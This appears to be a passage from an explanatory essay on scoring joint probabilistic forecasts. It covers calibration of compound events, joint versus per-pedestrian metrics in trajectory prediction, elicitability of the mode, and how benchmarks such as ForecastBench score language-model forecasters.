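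A proper score's guarantee holds only on average. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often five common scores could distinguish a wrong forecast from the truth with a limited number of cases. Across 19 kinds of error, the scores generally missed some basic ones. They illustrate the risk with a manager of solar plants who must promise electricity a day ahead and pays a heavy fine for any shortfall. If the forecast leaves out how the plants' outputs are linked, the manager may run only plants in one area, where a single bank of cloud can cut the output of all of them.

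### Checking events that depend on several parts

A joint forecast also gives a probability for any event that depends on several parts, such as "at least one power line fails" or "the Democrats win 51 seats". The evaluator can check the calibration of these probabilities in the usual way. In the hospital example, a forecaster who treats the two lines as independent gives 0.01 to both failing and 0.19 to at least one failing, but the true probabilities are 0.08 and 0.12. Over 100 storms, this forecaster would expect one blackout and see about eight. Each line would still fail in about ten storms, as forecast, so checking the lines separately would not reveal the error.

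With only ten storms, there is a 43% chance of no blackouts, and the evaluator would learn very little. An average Brier score could also hide the error, because Brier scores give little weight to rare events. For the event that both lines fail, the wrong forecast raises the expected Brier score by 7% and the log loss by 35%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions on events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips averages about 0.1, and so looks better. The paper recommends reporting calibration and the log score alongside the Brier score.

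Counting how many parts happen is a good way to detect weak correlations spread over many pairs. In the earlier example of 100 parts at 50% each, with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, a forecaster who assumes independence puts about a 4% probability on a total below 40 or above 60. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, such a result happens about half the time. A few cases would reveal the mistake, whereas testing any single pair would take hundreds.

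But each compound event provides only one count. Ten Senate elections take about 20 years, and a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the seat total only half the time would still have a 38% chance of being right in six or more of them. An evaluator who wants to test particular pairs of states should name them in advance, because testing all 595 pairs at the usual 5% significance level would make about 30 look wrong even if the forecasts were perfect.

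The evaluator should also measure calibration separately for each derived event. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calculates one expected calibration error for all of a forecaster's predictions. If an evaluator does this for the budget forecaster who multiplies, five of the six combinations fall in the group between 10% and 20%. Their forecast probabilities average 15%, and combinations in this group happen 20% of the time, which looks fairly good. But the group includes "fails, rise", which the forecaster puts at 16% and which happens 40% of the time, as well as two impossible combinations. The measured calibration error is 0.08, half the average error of 0.16 in the six probabilities.

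Simulated worlds avoid the shortage of cases because a program can replay the same situation many times. In one set of questions from *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark built on such worlds, the largest excess error was 0.448, on whether any city would be destroyed. The errors on the number of changes of government and on losing a given number of cities were 0.213 and 0.211. This is only weak evidence that derived events are harder for models to forecast, because the question about destroyed cities had just two items, and the error on which government would be in power on a given date was almost as high as the other two, at 0.191.

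### Pedestrians scored separately or together

Research on predicting how people walk shows how much the choice of score can matter. The usual test allows a model 20 predicted scenes, each with a path for every pedestrian, and counts only the best prediction. For years, researchers chose the best path for each pedestrian separately, even if the paths came from different scenes.

Suppose two friends walking side by side will either both turn left or both go straight. A model predicts one scene in which only the first friend turns and another in which only the second does. Whatever the friends do, each friend's actual path appears in one of the scenes. If each friend is scored separately on their best predicted path, the model's error is zero even though neither scene is right.

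Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) rescored existing methods in *Joint Metrics Matter* by choosing the best whole scene. The table shows average errors in metres over the five standard ETH/UCY recordings.

| Method | Best path for each pedestrian | Best whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.219 | 0.428 |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 | 0.384 |
| View Vertically | 0.267 | 0.408 |
| AgentFormer, also trained on whole scenes | 0.245 | 0.357 |

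MemoNet had the smallest error under the usual score but came third among the earlier methods when Weng and colleagues scored whole scenes. They describe whole-scene errors as about twice as large as the usual ones. In their averages, the ratio of whole-scene error to usual error ranges from 1.1 to 2.0 for this measure, and it grows with the size of the crowd. MemoNet's ratio was 1.2 in a recording with an average of 1.4 pedestrians and 2.8 in one with about 26.

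Part of that increase would appear even if everyone walked independently, because choosing a path for each of 26 people from 20 scenes allows 20²⁶ combinations, while scoring whole scenes allows only 20. The retrained AgentFormer's results are better evidence that interactions matter. Its error on whole scenes fell by 7% and its average collision rate by 16%, although its error for separate pedestrians rose slightly. Its predicted pedestrians still collided about ten times as often as real ones.

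In 2025, *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* still described ETH/UCY as the field's main benchmark and said that many methods continue to focus on one person at a time or don't handle interactions adequately.

### Scoring an answer that names one outcome

If a model answers only "fails, rise", a benchmark can score the answer as right or wrong. Over many questions, the scores measure how often the model's chosen combination happens, but not the probability the model gave it. A model that gives "fails, rise" a 40% chance gets the same score as one that gives it 99%.

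Marking answers right or wrong rewards reporting the joint mode. A quantity is elicitable if some score makes reporting it honestly the best strategy on average. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) notes that the mode of a finite list of outcomes is elicitable, but the mode's probability on its own is not. Suppose a vote has a 60% chance of passing in one case and a 60% chance of failing in another. The mode's probability is 0.6 in both cases, so a suitable score would have to make 0.6 the best answer in both. Because expected scores average, 0.6 would also be the best answer if the two cases were equally likely. But the vote would then have a 50% chance of passing, so the right answer would be 0.5.

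The solution is to ask for the outcome and its probability together. *FutureSim* (2026) lets a model name any outcomes and give each a probability. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors for the named outcomes and the actual one, so higher is better and naming nothing scores 0. In the budget example, "fails, rise" would score −0.20 on average if given with certainty and 0.16 if given at 40%, while the full table would score 0.34.

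The mode of a continuous quantity is much harder to score. Suppose the change in yields is almost equally likely to be anywhere between −0.10 and 0.10 percentage points, with a very slight peak at 0.03. A good score would have to favour the answer 0.03, but if the peak were at −0.05, it would have to favour −0.05. The results would look almost the same in both cases, so each answer's average score would hardly change. As the peaks become flatter, the two answers must end up with equal average scores. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, extend this argument to every range and show that the score then can't depend on the answer at all. Their proof covers even smooth distributions with a single peak. According to Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, asking for other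 quantities and calculating the mode from them doesn't help much either, because no finite number of standard ones is enough.

An evaluator can instead ask for the most likely interval of a fixed width and count a hit if the result falls inside it. The budget example similarly defines "unchanged" as a move of less than 0.02 points. The width affects the answer, so the evaluator must choose it before the forecast.

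The evaluator should also announce how forecasts will be scored, because the score affects which forecast is best to give. Gneiting cites surveys in which businesses often judged forecasts by their percentage error. In his simulation, the best strategy under that measure was to forecast a number as close to zero as possible, which would be useless for planning stock. For a compound event, the evaluator should announce which combinations count as separate outcomes, whether a partly correct answer earns anything, and how a forecast is scored if the actual outcome isn't on the forecaster's list.

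A small change to a proper score can change which forecasts it rewards. The Brier Index, now the main measure on the public benchmark ForecastBench, is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score after an adjustment for difficulty (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula). A reader pointed out that for a single question the index falls linearly with the gap between the forecast and the result. A forecaster who gives the budget a 60% chance would expect a better score by saying 100%, so the index would reward naming the most likely outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, accepted the correction. The benchmark's rankings aren't affected because the square root is taken only after averaging over all the questions.

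### What current benchmarks score

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) originally tested joint forecasts directly, in rounds of 1,000 questions, half of which paired two ordinary yes/no questions. Models gave a probability for each of the four combinations (both happen, only the first, only the second, neither). Peng and colleagues, who use the benchmark's data, average the four squared errors, which gives a quarter of the joint Brier score. For the pair "budget passes" and "yields rise", the true joint probabilities would score 0.12 on average, and forecasts made by multiplying the two events' separate probabilities would score 0.18, so this score detects dependence.

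Models did badly on these questions in 2024. On ordinary questions, the best model's Brier score was 0.122, compared with 0.096 for superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). With the pairs included, the scores were 0.130 and 0.076. The superforecasters never saw the pairs, so Karger and colleagues multiplied the superforecasters' separate forecasts as if the events were independent. The results still beat the models' joint forecasts, so missing correlations was probably not the models' main problem. The events in many of the pairs may also have been nearly independent, in which case multiplying good separate forecasts would work well.

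The combination questions seem to have disappeared since then. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes rounds of 500 yes/no questions, half from prediction markets and half from datasets, and lists the restriction to yes/no questions as a limitation. Epoch AI's description of the benchmark lists the same two types and doesn't mention combinations.

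Other benchmarks don't appear to score joint forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compares seven benchmarks, including its own, on features such as calibration and protection against leaked answers, but not on whether they score joint forecasts. Each of its own questions is about one event. FutureSim's score would work for combinations of events if each named outcome specified the result of every part.

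ForecastBench's old format also allows a more direct test of whether a model's forecasts account for how events are connected. Models forecast the two questions in each pair both separately and together, so an evaluator can multiply a model's separate probabilities and compare the log loss of the product with that of the joint forecast. If the joint forecast scores no better on pairs that are clearly related, such as a recession and a record high for the stock market, considering the events together did not improve the model's forecasts.
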